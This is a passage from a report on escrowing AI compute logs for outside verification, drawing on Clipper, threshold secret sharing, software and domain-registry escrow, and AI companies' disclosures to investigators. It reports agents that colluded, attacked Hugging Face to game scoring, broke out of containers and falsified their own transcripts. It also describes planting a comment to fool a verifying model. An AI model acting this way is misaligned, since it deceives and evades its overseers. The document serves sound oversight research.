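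The design includes an appeals procedure, since the model will make mistakes. If the box flags an innocent job, some fact should exist that would clear it, and the company is most likely to know it. The company has a fixed period to respond. It can correct a small error in the data, such as a misspelling that caused the mistake, and have the box repeat the check. Or it can propose a second question whose answer would explain the flag. For example, a suspicious mention of a public figure might be the internal name of a product. The box processes the appeal under instructions that both sides have signed, so the company does not have to reveal the record and the verifier cannot use the appeal to widen the inquiry.

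A dishonest company could keep appealing with small changes until the flag was removed. The box therefore publishes a permanent list of appeals, including the rejected ones, with a few words on each correction it accepted. Repeated failed attempts would distinguish a cheating company from an honest one, whose list would show an occasional correction.

This procedure would need two changes for compute logs. A corrected record would no longer match its fingerprint, so the correction would have to be a new entry beside the old one. The procedure would also have to allow for the fact that an innocent company may be unable to clear itself. If rlopez left without writing down what evals.py was for, the company could not answer a second question about it.

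The designers acknowledge several other limits:

- Attackers can sometimes extract secrets from trusted execution environments, for example by measuring how long operations take. Cankaya does not expect rival states to trust commercial chip makers to keep out foreign governments, or even their own.
- Both sides need to be able to examine the model, so the company can practise on an identical copy until it finds a text that fools it. It might hide a comment in train.py that tells the model to call the job harmless. The box could choose at random among several models, and each side could add a filter that the other cannot see.
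- Some questions need information that the box may not have, such as how the company's scheduling software assigns chips.
- The box cannot tell whether the company has left records out. A human auditor would have to return regularly to check that the company's working systems still feed it.

A prototype runs sample plans on real hardware, but anyone can sign in as both parties, and no opponent has seriously tried to break it. The private key also works only on the chip that created it and only with the same version of the program. If that chip failed and there were no spare key, nobody could decrypt the logs. An agreement meant to last for years would probably need a spare key and someone to hold it.

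### The Clipper chip and its critics

In April 1993 the White House announced the Clipper chip, which the National Security Agency had designed to encrypt telephone calls. Each chip had its own key, made of two parts that were useless separately. The National Institute of Standards and Technology was to hold one part and a division of the Treasury Department the other. With each call, the chip sent the key to that call, encrypted with the chip's own key. Investigators with legal authority for a wiretap could obtain both parts, combine them and decrypt the call.

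Both holders belonged to the executive branch, as did the FBI, which would be one of the main users. Under the Justice Department's 1994 procedures, if officials broke the rules for releasing keys, a defendant could not use that to have evidence thrown out.

The chip also had a flaw that let users defeat the escrow and keep the encryption. Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, demonstrated it in 1994. The receiving chip tested the block of data meant for investigators with a checksum that had only 65,536 possible values, so a user could try random blocks until one passed. The call would then go through, but the block would be useless to investigators. An escrow for compute logs would have the same weakness if nobody tested whether the deposited key opened the logs. Few people bought Clipper phones, and the government dropped the scheme within a few years.

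Officials then promoted other systems, including some in which private companies would hold the keys. Abelson and ten other cryptographers and computer scientists criticized such plans in *The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, and Trusted Third-Party Encryption* (1997). They argued that any spare key creates a second way into the data, outside the user's control, which thieves and corrupt insiders can also use. A collection of keys is an especially attractive target, because one break-in can expose many people. Good communication systems delete the key after each conversation so nobody can steal it later. Escrow removes this protection. The government also wanted access within two hours, at any time of day. Abelson and colleagues doubted that anyone could run such a system securely for millions of users and thousands of police forces.

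The objections about scale and speed matter much less for compute logs, because perhaps a few dozen operators would take part and a release could take days. The logs also have to be kept for as long as somebody may need to check them, whereas callers have no reason to keep the key to a finished call. But the objection that key holders are attractive targets is stronger, since a few holders might have the keys to logs that reveal the training methods of every leading AI company. Operators could limit the damage from a breach by changing keys every month and having the holders destroy each key when its logs expire.

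Later events have supported the warning about targets. In 2004 and 2005 intruders activated wiretapping functions in Vodafone's Greek network and listened to about 100 phones, including the prime minister's. In 2024 hackers whom the US government linked to China broke into several American telephone companies. That November, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency said the hackers had copied customers' call records and some information covered by court-ordered law enforcement requests. Neither breach involved an escrowed key, and in both the intruders had to get past only the telephone company, so the breaches are stronger evidence against relying on one holder than against dividing a key. They also suggest that anyone who holds keys to AI companies' logs should expect attacks from foreign intelligence services.

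### Any three of five holders

Clipper needed both parts of the key, so either agency could have blocked a release by losing its part or refusing to cooperate. Threshold secret sharing, which Adi Shamir and George Blakley invented independently in 1979, avoids this problem. In Shamir's method, the secret is the point where a curve crosses the vertical axis. Three points determine a parabola, so to let any three of five holders recover the secret, the operator draws a random parabola through it and gives each holder a different point on the curve.

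Suppose the secret is 42 and the parabola is *y* = 42 + 7*x* + 3*x*². Five holders each receive one of its values at *x* = 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, which are 52, 68, 90, 118 and 152. Any three holders can work out the curve and therefore the secret. With the first three values, the calculation reduces to 3 × 52 − 3 × 68 + 90 = 42. Two holders cannot do it, because many parabolas pass through their two points and cross the vertical axis in different places. Real systems calculate with remainders after division by a very large prime number, so two shares reveal nothing about the secret.

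Suppose each share has a 5 percent chance of leaking in a given year, independently of the others. The key is exposed if at least three of the five leak, and the probability of that is

10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.0012, or 0.12 percent.

The 10 is the number of ways to choose which three shares leak, and the 5 is the number of ways to choose four. A release fails if at least three holders do not respond. If each fails to respond 10 percent of the time, the probability is

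10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.0086, or about 0.9 percent.

The same method gives the figures for other arrangements.

| Shares needed | Key exposed within a year | Release fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 5% | 10% |
| 2 of 2, as with Clipper | 0.25% | 19% |
| 2 of 3 | 0.7% | 2.8% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.12% | 0.9% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.003% | 8% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.00003% | 41% |

Requiring every holder makes the key very safe and often unusable. Three of five does much better than a single holder on both counts.

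But leaks accumulate. Over ten years, each share has a 40 percent chance of leaking, and the chance that at least three leak rises to 32 percent. The holders can prevent this accumulation by replacing their shares each year with new shares of the same key and destroying the old ones. A thief would then have to steal three shares within one year, and the ten-year risk would fall to just over 1 percent.

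These figures assume that the holders fail independently, which they may not. If all five use the same software, one flaw could expose every share at once. A 1 percent yearly chance of such a flaw would raise the risk of exposure from 0.12 percent to about 1.1 percent, and adding more holders with the same software would not help. To fail independently, the holders would need different software, suppliers and staff.

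Pressure from a government can have the same effect. If three of the five holders are in one country, a single law or secret court order could force them to rebuild the key. It could also forbid them to cooperate, which would leave the other two unable to release anything. With this threshold, no government, or group of allied governments that might act together, should have power over more than two holders.

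The threshold also does not control how the key is used once it is rebuilt. Whoever has it can read everything it opens and keep a copy. To limit the exposure, the operator could use a separate key for each week's log, and the holders could agree to combine their shares only inside a sealed room. A release for one suspicious job would then expose at most a week of records, and only to the computers in the room.

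Finally, the key is useless if the encrypted log is gone, and an operator that keeps the log on its own disks can delete it. An outside custodian could keep the encrypted copy, but that copy would then have to leave the site. The alternative is a locked store on the operator's site that neither side can open or wipe alone, which would need the same guards and inspections as a sealed room.

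## Three occasions when outsiders were given confidential AI records

Nobody has publicly tested an escrow of compute logs, but outsiders have recently seen other AI records that companies normally keep private. In 2026, OpenAI let investigators read the transcripts of agents that had attacked another company, and Anthropic showed reviewers an unredacted report on the risks of its models. In a copyright case, a court ordered OpenAI to give newspapers millions of its users' conversations.

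### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills on a benchmark called ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into a piece of software through one particular flaw, without help from other agents. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Many had impossible tasks, and they were trying to find out how the scoring worked so that they could cheat.

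On 29 July OpenAI agreed to an investigation by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report the results in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of them work for METR and the third for Redwood Research, another AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits.

The agreement listed seven questions and covered 26 June to 13 July. OpenAI's technical report describes agents communicating in unexpected ways as early as May, but the investigators could not look into that. They also could not assess OpenAI's safeguards or planned fixes. They could ask for records but not search OpenAI's systems themselves, and they could not question the unreleased model that ran about 95 percent of the agents, because OpenAI had shut it down.

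OpenAI chose the first transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face. The investigators kept asking for more.

| Visit | Agent transcripts | Message board entries | Estimated coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80, then about 200 more | About 150,000, then 1.2 million | Unknown |
| 5–6 August | About 285 | 1.2 million | About 30% of activity in the attack |
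| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | 1.2 million | Just over 90% of activity on the message board |

To estimate what share of messages the transcripts covered, the investigators drew messages at random from the board and looked for the transcripts in which agents had written them. On the second visit, they could trace only 3 of 15 messages about the attack. OpenAI repeated the test with about 300 messages, estimated the coverage at roughly 30 percent and collected a larger set of transcripts. With that set, the investigators matched 99 of 100 random messages to an agent. If the set had covered only 95 percent of messages, the chance of matching at least 99 would have been about 4 percent. An auditor could test a compute log the same way, by picking jobs from a separate record, such as network traffic, and looking for them in the log.

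Some of the agents had falsified the transcripts, which a summary could easily have missed. They wrongly believed that an automated scorer would read the transcripts to check how they had solved their tasks, so they built tools that made a transcript show one command while the machine ran another. In one test, a command that should have printed REAL appeared to print SPOOFTEST. At least 96 transcripts, or about 7 percent, contained falsified steps. The investigators found only small, obvious tests, but could not rule out subtler ones.

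This means a compute job may be able to alter its own log before anyone fingerprints it. The logging program therefore has to run somewhere the job cannot reach, and the agents in this case broke out of the software containers meant to isolate them.

Other gaps had more ordinary causes. When a container reset itself, it erased recent activity, and the investigators estimated that they lost 3 to 4 percent of the agents' activity to these resets. The transcripts also gave no times for individual actions, and OpenAI said it could not reconstruct them in the time available. The investigators estimated the times from moments when an agent had checked a clock, usually to within a minute, but a few estimates were hours off. A deposit check that tested only whether the files opened would not have detected these gaps.

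By the time OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, agents had gained administrator access to the system it ran on. They could have edited or deleted messages before then, although the investigators thought this unlikely. Daily deposits with an outside custodian would have left the agents much less time to tamper with the messages.

### Who paid for the reading

Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, so the investigators had AI agents do most of the reading. METR takes no payment for such work, but OpenAI gave it free use of its models, worth about $400,000. The model that did the reading, GPT-5.6 Sol, also ran about 5 percent of the attacking agents. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) pointed out the connection but described it as one between models from the same family.

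The model overlooked a large amount of data while preparing one chart, and it tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about. When an agent gave malicious code a harmless label, the model's account did not make clear that the label was deceptive. Wijk and colleagues saw no sign that the model had lied to them, but were not confident that they would have noticed. One reader in the LessWrong discussion of the report thought the method would fail badly if models really were scheming together.

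A verifier with the right to open a large log would therefore also need the computing power to read it, preferably supplied by someone other than the operator. An escrow agreement could set aside money for this.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information in the report, although it had agreed that METR could describe the scope and terms of the work. The private version contained over 100 excerpts from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others. They acknowledged that some of their drafting decisions were affected by not wanting to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, but they stood by their conclusions.

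### The examples missing from Anthropic's risk report

METR's work on Anthropic's risk report was much more limited. Anthropic argued in the report that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment, in which a model acts on aims its developers did not intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, which was fuller than the public one but still the company's own account, and they had no raw logs to compare it with.

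The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to do such harm. But examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The public version, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), does describe the monitoring and its limitations in a long appendix.

Anthropic had the right to redact the review or veto its publication but did neither, and METR made only minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments. Readers still do not know what the examples were, so they have to trust METR's judgment of them.

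Anthropic has since given METR more access. According to Akinai's Japanese article *Anthropic gives six people at METR staff-like internal access* (2026), the company announced on 15 October that six METR staff could use its internal tools and systems almost as freely as its own risk team. It also gave up any veto over their risk analysis but kept the right to redact. It heavily redacted METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

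METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other AI developers. METR had secured the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and it published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. The same could easily happen with compute logs, because their most informative entries are also the most useful to rivals.

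Preparing records for METR also helped Anthropic find a gap in its own search for incidents. In July the company had disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models got into other organizations' systems during tests. It had found them by having AI search about 141,000 transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that in August, while collecting transcripts for METR, staff came across a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious.

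### The newspapers' demand for ChatGPT logs

OpenAI released its users' conversations unwillingly, as part of a lawsuit. The New York Times and other newspapers are suing the company for using their articles to train ChatGPT, which they say sometimes repeats articles almost word for word. They wanted the chat logs as evidence. In May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep logs that it would otherwise have deleted. OpenAI objected that this would harm its users' privacy, but District Judge Sidney Stein left the order in place in June, Law360 reported. OpenAI no longer had to keep new chats after that September.

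The newspapers then asked for 20 million conversations, and Judge Wang granted the request on 7 November 2025. She gave OpenAI until 14 November, or a week after it finished removing identifying details, to hand them over. She also told both sides to keep discussing ways to protect users.

OpenAI asked Judge Wang to reconsider and filed a formal objection with Judge Stein. Its security chief, Dane Stuckey, argued that handing over the logs would disregard long-standing privacy standards, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI ordered to turn over 20 million ChatGPT chats*. Judge Wang refused to change her order in early December. She found that OpenAI had raised no new facts and had not shown how its users' privacy was at risk, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025). Judge Stein upheld her orders in early January 2026.

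Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When chats become evidence* (2026) lists three safeguards on which Judge Wang relied:

- The newspapers would receive 20 million conversations out of tens of billions.
- OpenAI would first remove details that identified users.
- A protective order already restricted what the parties could do with each other's evidence. Analytics Insight's *Judge Orders OpenAI to Hand Over 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* reports that the terms included an "attorneys' eyes only" category, which would keep the logs from the newspapers' own staff.

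According to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*, both judges rejected OpenAI's offer to search the logs itself and hand over only conversations that involved the newspapers. Judge Wang reasoned that the other conversations could bear on OpenAI's fair use defense. They would also help the newspapers estimate how common copying was. If one conversation in a million repeated an article, a representative sample of 20 million would contain about 20 such cases. A search that returned only those 20 would not show how rare they were, and nobody outside OpenAI could tell how many it had missed. METR's experience supports the judges' decision, since OpenAI's first searches for METR's investigators captured only about 30 percent of the activity in the attack, even though OpenAI was cooperating.

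In March 2026 Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). These logs dated from before OpenAI introduced a filter to stop ChatGPT from repeating protected text, so they could show copying that later logs would not. She put off deciding on the newspapers' request to penalize OpenAI. Her order was the most recent widely reported one on the logs. The protective order covers the logs, so the public has seen little of their contents.

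### Access that depends on the company

In both of METR's cases, the company decided which records to show and what METR could publish. An operator with that power can narrow an inquiry without deliberately hiding anything. OpenAI's dates excluded the events in May, and its first searches missed most of the attack. But OpenAI invited the investigators back twice, which made the report much stronger. METR's freedom to describe its limits may have encouraged this, because METR would otherwise have reported that the transcripts covered less than a third of the activity.

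The newspapers did not depend on OpenAI's goodwill, but their process took much longer than METR's. OpenAI was still contesting the order for 20 million conversations two months after Judge Wang issued it, whereas METR published its report four weeks after reaching an agreement with OpenAI. An escrow agreement could combine some advantages of both if it specified the records and the deadlines before anyone had a reason to argue about them.

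Outsiders also depend on employees willing to talk to them. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. By 2 October 2026, Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) had reported that the company had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, and that some material might have gone to an outside safety organization.

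Chan (2026) gives both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out. It gave no further details. Korbak said the company told him he was fired for how he communicated with METR. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on ways to keep AI systems open to monitoring. According to the three researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

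The public evidence does not settle who is right. Even if OpenAI's account is correct, other employees may now hesitate before answering an outsider's question, and the three researchers said they feared this. With automatic deposits, employees would not have to decide which records to share. Someone would still have to explain the entries, so an escrow agreement would need to name the staff who may do so and protect them from retaliation.

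A verifier also has to know that something has happened. The fourth incident that Anthropic disclosed took place in January 2026, but the company did not find it until August. For about seven months, it could not have warned the affected organization, which may have had no other reason to ask for the records. An escrow that released records only at the victim's request might have released nothing in that time, so at least one release condition should not depend on the victim.

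### What a court could demand from an escrow

An escrow contract would probably not have kept the ChatGPT logs from the newspapers. In American civil cases, each side generally has to produce relevant material under its control, even if someone else stores it. The other side can also subpoena the custodian directly. An agreement between the operator and the custodian to release the logs only after an auditor's finding would not bind the judge, or the newspapers, which never signed it.

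A court can obtain logs only if they are relevant to the case, and the judge has to weigh their value against the burden of producing them. The court may be unable to compel a custodian abroad, but it can still order the operator to ask for its records back. A custodian with only fingerprints of the logs has almost nothing useful to hand over, and a person with one share of a split key cannot decrypt the logs alone. These arrangements protect the custodian's copy much better than the operator's own.

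Compute logs would interest some of the same plaintiffs. The row for mchen's job names the dataset web-mix-v9, and a newspaper that suspected the company of training on its articles would want to know what that dataset contained. Removing names would protect mchen and the company's customers, but it would help less than it did with the chats, because the code and the data recipe would still be in the log. To protect those, the company would have to rely mostly on a protective order and on the discretion of the lawyers and experts who read the files.

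A detailed log made for a verifier could become evidence in lawsuits over copyright, patents or privacy, so companies negotiating an escrow have a reason to record as little as the agreement allows. An agreed deletion date would limit the risk, unless a court ordered the custodian to keep everything, as Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to do in 2025.

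## Source-code and domain-registry escrow

Businesses have put software in escrow for decades. A company that depends on a supplier's program usually does not receive the source code, the text that programmers write, because most suppliers keep it secret. Without the code, the company's staff cannot easily repair or change the program, and nobody could maintain it if the supplier closed. The supplier therefore deposits the code with an escrow agent, who gives it to the customer only if the supplier fails.

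### A contract among three parties

*Understanding Software Escrows* (2022), a guide from the American escrow agent EscrowTech, describes the source code as the minimum deposit. The supplier may add documentation, build instructions and software tools. These matter because a program can consist of thousands of files, and an outsider may not know which tools turn them into a working product.

The supplier also has to keep the deposit up to date. Escrow London's *Single Beneficiary SaaS Escrow Agreement Template* requires a first deposit within 20 business days of signing and another after each new release of the product. That may mean a few deposits a year, whereas a compute log gains entries all day.

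The usual release conditions resemble those in Codekeeper's AI escrow: insolvency, an end to support, or a serious breach that the supplier does not put right in time. Iron Mountain's *Source Code Escrow* covers the same ground in broader terms, as a failure to support the software because of bankruptcy, insolvency or other reasons. A customer's request for the code goes through several steps:

1. The customer tells the agent in writing that a release condition has occurred.
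2. The agent notifies the supplier. An Iron Mountain clause in Law Insider's *Common use of Contrary Instructions Clause in Contracts* gives the supplier ten business days to send "contrary instructions". These are a signed statement that the condition has not occurred or that the supplier has cured it.
3. If the supplier sends nothing, the agent releases the code.
4. If the supplier objects, the agent sends the customer a copy of the objection. It normally keeps the deposit until the two sides agree or an arbitrator or court decides.

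The agent therefore never has to judge who is right, which suits a business that earns modest fees and does not want to be sued. But one signed letter stops the release, whether or not its claims are true. An AI company under suspicion would almost certainly send that letter, and the verifier would then have to wait for the arbitrator's decision. An agreement on compute logs could set the arbitrator a deadline and require the operator to preserve its other evidence in the meantime.

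After a release, the customer can normally use the code only to keep the software running for its own business, and must keep it confidential. A verifier would need wider permission, since it might want to show the records to a regulator or a court, but it would not need to run the operator's code for its own benefit.

### When the supplier goes bankrupt

Bankruptcy is one of the events customers most want escrow to cover, but for a few years American law made escrow unreliable when it happened. A bankrupt company can ask the court for permission to "reject" a contract under which both sides still have duties. Rejection counts as a breach, and the other side can claim damages, though it may recover little. *Trademarks & Section 365(n)* (Meisler, Esteves et al., 2018) describes how a federal appeals court ruled in 1985 that rejecting a technology license also ended the licensee's right to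 use the technology. Under that ruling, a software customer could have obtained the code from escrow but had no right to use it.

Congress responded in 1988 by adding section 365(n) to the Bankruptcy Code. Cooley's *Section 365(n) of the United States Bankruptcy Code* (2008) reproduces the text. If the bankrupt supplier rejects the license, the customer can either treat the contract as over or keep its rights as they stood just before the bankruptcy and continue paying royalties. The section also covers agreements supplementary to the license, so lawyers usually state in an escrow agreement that it is supplementary. The trustee managing the bankrupt company may not interfere with the customer's right to get the material from a third party, such as an escrow agent.

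Section 365(n) gives the customer no rights in anything the supplier creates after the bankruptcy filing, according to FindLaw's *Bankruptcy Code Section 365(n) Protects Licensees Right to Continued Use*. The customer can enforce an exclusive license but cannot make the supplier perform its other duties, such as fixing faults.

Section 365(n) would probably do little for a verifier of compute logs. The U.S. statute that added it defines intellectual property to include trade secrets and copyrighted works, which would cover much of what the logs contain. But the section protects licensees, and a verifier has a right to inspect records, not a license to use them. If an AI company went bankrupt, its trustee might reject the escrow agreement and stop making deposits. The trustee might also demand the old deposits back, because the company's training methods could be among its most valuable remaining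 assets. Lawyers could try to write the verifier's rights as a license, but that would not secure records made after the bankruptcy filing, when a new owner might be running the chips. A law requiring the deposits would be safer than a contract.

### Testing the deposit

An escrow agent can store a deposit for years without knowing whether it works. Iron Mountain's *Escrow Protection for Licensees* warns customers that, without testing, they cannot be sure the software will be complete, usable or even readable. Agents therefore sell several levels of test. The last column of the table below suggests an equivalent of each for a compute log.

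| Test | What the agent does | What the test can miss | Rough equivalent for a compute log |
|---|---|---|---|
| File listing | Opens the deposit and lists the files | Files with the right names and the wrong contents | Open the log, count the rows and look for missing days |
| Inventory | Checks that the tools and build instructions are there | Instructions that do not work | Check that the code and data named in each row are available |
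| Build | Turns the source code into a working program | An old version of the product | Re-run a sample of jobs |
| Comparison and use | Compares the result with the customer's copy and tries it out | Changes made after the test | Compare each re-run with the result recorded at the time |

The supplier has to help with these tests. According to Iron Mountain's *Escrow Verification Services FAQ*, the supplier first completes a questionnaire, which Iron Mountain uses to set the scope of the tests and a fixed price. The company relies on the supplier's estimate of how long the program takes to build and on the supplier's word that the instructions are adequate.

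There is little good evidence on how often deposits turn out to be faulty. Iron Mountain claims in the same FAQ that much deposited source code is not "ready to use" when a customer receives it, but it gives no figure there, and it sells the tests that would fix the problem. SCL's *Investing in business continuity*, written for technology lawyers, lists three common causes of inadequate escrow, one of which is treating the agreement as a rigid set of standard terms. It is plausible that many untested deposits are faulty, since customers rarely need to open them and a bad one can go unnoticed for years.

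### The records RegisterFly kept to itself

In 2007 an escrow required by contract turned out not to exist. The nonprofit ICANN coordinates the internet's domain names. For each ending, such as .org, one company, the registry, keeps the master list of names. Other companies, the registrars, sell names to the public and keep customer records. One registrar, RegisterFly, had about 100,000 customers and a million names when its owners fell out and its systems began to fail. It did not renew names that customers had paid to keep. ICANN's *Registerfly and Registrars* (2007) puts the reported losses at hundreds or possibly thousands of names, while Out-Law, a legal news site, cited reports of more than 75,000 in January alone.

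Since 2000 ICANN's contract had required registrars to put their customer data in escrow, but ICANN had never set the system up, as Levine (2007) pointed out in *Registerfly Victims Really Stuck*. ICANN therefore had to get the data from RegisterFly, which did not want to hand it over. On 21 February 2007 ICANN gave RegisterFly 15 working days to fix its breaches and demanded to inspect and copy its records. RegisterFly refused to let two ICANN employees into its offices, and on 5 March it supplied only part of the data. ICANN also collected what it could from the companies that ran RegisterFly's technical systems, and went to court. On 16 April, nearly eight weeks after ICANN's first demand, a federal judge ordered RegisterFly to supply all its customer data within 48 hours.

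A working escrow would have saved most of that time, but even a complete, readable deposit might not have shown who owned every name. Many customers had registered their names through privacy services, which put their own details in the record instead of the owner's. Levine quotes an Associated Press report in which ICANN blamed these services for much of the missing data. A compute log could have a similar gap if staff ran jobs from a shared account, because the user field would show that account instead of mchen.

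RegisterFly had also never passed ICANN's approval process. It gained its approved status through Top Class Names, a small approved company that changed its name and then its management. An escrow of compute logs would need terms that bind anyone who buys the operator or its chips.

ICANN has since filled the gap. Under its 2024 rules, registrars make a full deposit every week, and those with at least 100,000 transactions a quarter also deposit their changes on the other days. They can use an agent that ICANN provides for free.

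### Daily deposits from domain registries

The registries, which keep the master lists, were already making weekly deposits when RegisterFly failed. Their present arrangement resembles a continuous deposit of compute logs more closely than source-code escrow does. ICANN's *Base Registry Agreement* (2026), the contract for the next group of new domain endings, requires a registry to start making deposits within 14 days after its ending goes live.

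1. Every Sunday, the registry sends the agent a full copy of its database. On the other six days, it can send only what has changed since the last deposit.
2. The registry encrypts each deposit with the agent's public key, so that only the agent can read it. It adds a digital signature, which lets the agent confirm who sent the file and that nobody has altered it on the way.
3. The registry states in writing to both the agent and ICANN that it has inspected the deposit and that the deposit is complete and accurate. It may not delegate this statement to the agent.
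4. Within 24 hours, the agent checks the signature, decrypts the deposit, tests its format and completeness, and reports the result to ICANN. If a deposit is faulty or does not arrive, the agent has 24 hours to alert both ICANN and the registry, which must start fixing the problem.
5. The agent keeps each deposit for a year.

With daily reports, ICANN would notice within about a day if a registry stopped making deposits. It had let the deposit requirement for registrars go unused for seven years. The registry pays the agent's fees, but to protect the agent's independence, the agreement requires the agent to tell ICANN if the registry falls behind. ICANN can then pay the fees itself and reclaim the money.

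ICANN can refuse the registry's choice of escrow agent, inspect the agent's records and appoint an outside auditor. If a court demands the data, the agent must tell ICANN and the registry, unless the law forbids it, and give them time to challenge the order. A similar clause in a compute-log escrow agreement would at least give an operator warning of a demand like the newspapers' for ChatGPT logs.

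The agent must give ICANN every deposit it holds within 24 hours if ICANN states in writing that one of these events has occurred:

- The registry's contract has ended.
- The registry has gone eight days, counted from a Sunday, without making a valid full deposit.
- The registry has stopped normal business or become insolvent.
- A critical function has failed and ICANN has invoked its emergency powers.
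- A court or government body has ordered the release.
- ICANN is entitled to the data under its right to audit the registry.

The registry does not get ten days to object, and the agent does not have to investigate whether ICANN's statement is true. ICANN needs the data quickly because websites and email addresses can stop working when a registry fails. Backup operators under contract with ICANN can rebuild a failed registry from the deposited data and run it until ICANN finds a permanent replacement. In December 2017, ICANN used this emergency program for .wed, a little-used domain ending for weddings, and chose Nominet, which runs .uk, as the temporary operator.

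Registries accept such a one-sided arrangement partly because ICANN does not compete with them and wants the data so that it can keep their customers' domain names working. AI companies would have more reason to resist if the verifier, or a government close to one of their rivals, could open their logs by sending a letter. They would also object to an escrow agent that can decrypt everything on arrival. Similar automated checks could still run on compute logs inside a sealed room or a trusted execution environment, with only the daily pass or fail result going to the verifier.

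The rule on missed deposits would also work less well for compute logs. When a registry stops depositing, ICANN receives the earlier deposits, and last week's list of domain names is nearly as useful as today's. If an AI company stopped depositing on the day it began a forbidden training run, the earlier logs might contain no evidence of the run. A missed deposit would therefore also have to trigger an inspection of the company's chips.

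### Source code without a subpoena

Regulators have also tried to get access to secret code by rule, without having a third party hold it. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees American futures markets, proposed Regulation Automated Trading (Regulation AT) in December 2015. Automated trading had helped set off a sudden market collapse in May 2010, and in 2012 a coding error cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million. The proposal would have required automated trading firms to keep their source code and a record of who made each important change, when and why. Officials could have inspected both without a subpoena, under the rules for ordinary business records.

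CFTC's *Regulation Automated Trading* (2016) summarizes the reaction to the rule. Firms objected that the code was among their most valuable property and that hackers might steal it from government computers. Some argued that the rule would violate the Constitution, and several doubted that the CFTC could understand the code. Many wanted the CFTC to obtain a subpoena each time it wanted the code. Some critics thought they would have to send their code to a central repository, which the CFTC said it had never intended. The advocacy group Better Markets supported the rule, arguing that officials would otherwise face the impossible task of reconstructing a manipulative program from market data alone.

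The CFTC revised the proposal in November 2016 so that staff could no longer ask for the code on their own authority. They would need a subpoena or a "special call", a demand for records that the commissioners had approved. Officials might then read the code at the firm's offices or on computers without a network connection, although the rule did not require them to.

The revision also required firms to keep their log files for five years. Participants at a CFTC meeting had explained that source code alone might not reveal why a program had made a particular trade, because the cause could lie in the market data or a changed setting. A verifier would have the same trouble judging mchen's train.py without the dataset. But the CFTC asked firms to keep only the logs they already produced in the ordinary course of business, so a firm that produced none would have had nothing to keep. A rule on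 compute logs would have to require companies to create the records as well as keep them.

The commissioners approved the revision by two votes to one, with J. Christopher Giancarlo against. His *Statement of Dissent by Commissioner J. Christopher Giancarlo* (2016) argued that a special call would be no faster than a subpoena, since both needed a vote of the commissioners, but would deny the owner of the code the chance to challenge it. Crowell & Moring's *Flash Crash Fears Subvert Trade Secret Protection of Source Code* (2016) also noted that there was no procedure for disputing a special call. Giancarlo complained that nothing would stop the officials who watched the markets from passing the code to the enforcement division. He also doubted that the government could keep the code secure, citing hackers' theft of 21.5 million records from the federal personnel office. He wanted the rule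 itself to require officials to read the code on the owner's premises or on offline computers, and to return it afterwards.

In June 2020 the CFTC voted three to two to withdraw the whole proposal, which also contained detailed requirements for risk controls and for registering trading firms. In CFTC's *Regulation Automated Trading; Withdrawal* (2020), the majority rejected any policy of making firms hand over source code without a subpoena. Chairman Heath Tarbert called the source-code provision the most problematic part of the proposal, and another commissioner thought it was probably unconstitutional. The majority also considered the risk controls too rigid for a fast-changing market. One of the two dissenters, Dan Berkovitz, conceded that parts of the proposal "may have been a bridge too far" but thought the rest contained useful ideas.

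Regulation AT failed for several reasons, so its failure does not prove that companies will always defeat such a rule, and the EU's AI Act now gives regulators access to source code in some circumstances. Escrow could answer two of Giancarlo's complaints. The operator could take its objection to a neutral arbitrator before the custodian released anything, and the agreement could specify where officials read the records and who else may see them. Escrow would not satisfy firms that object to any copy outside their control.

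### A depositor with something to hide

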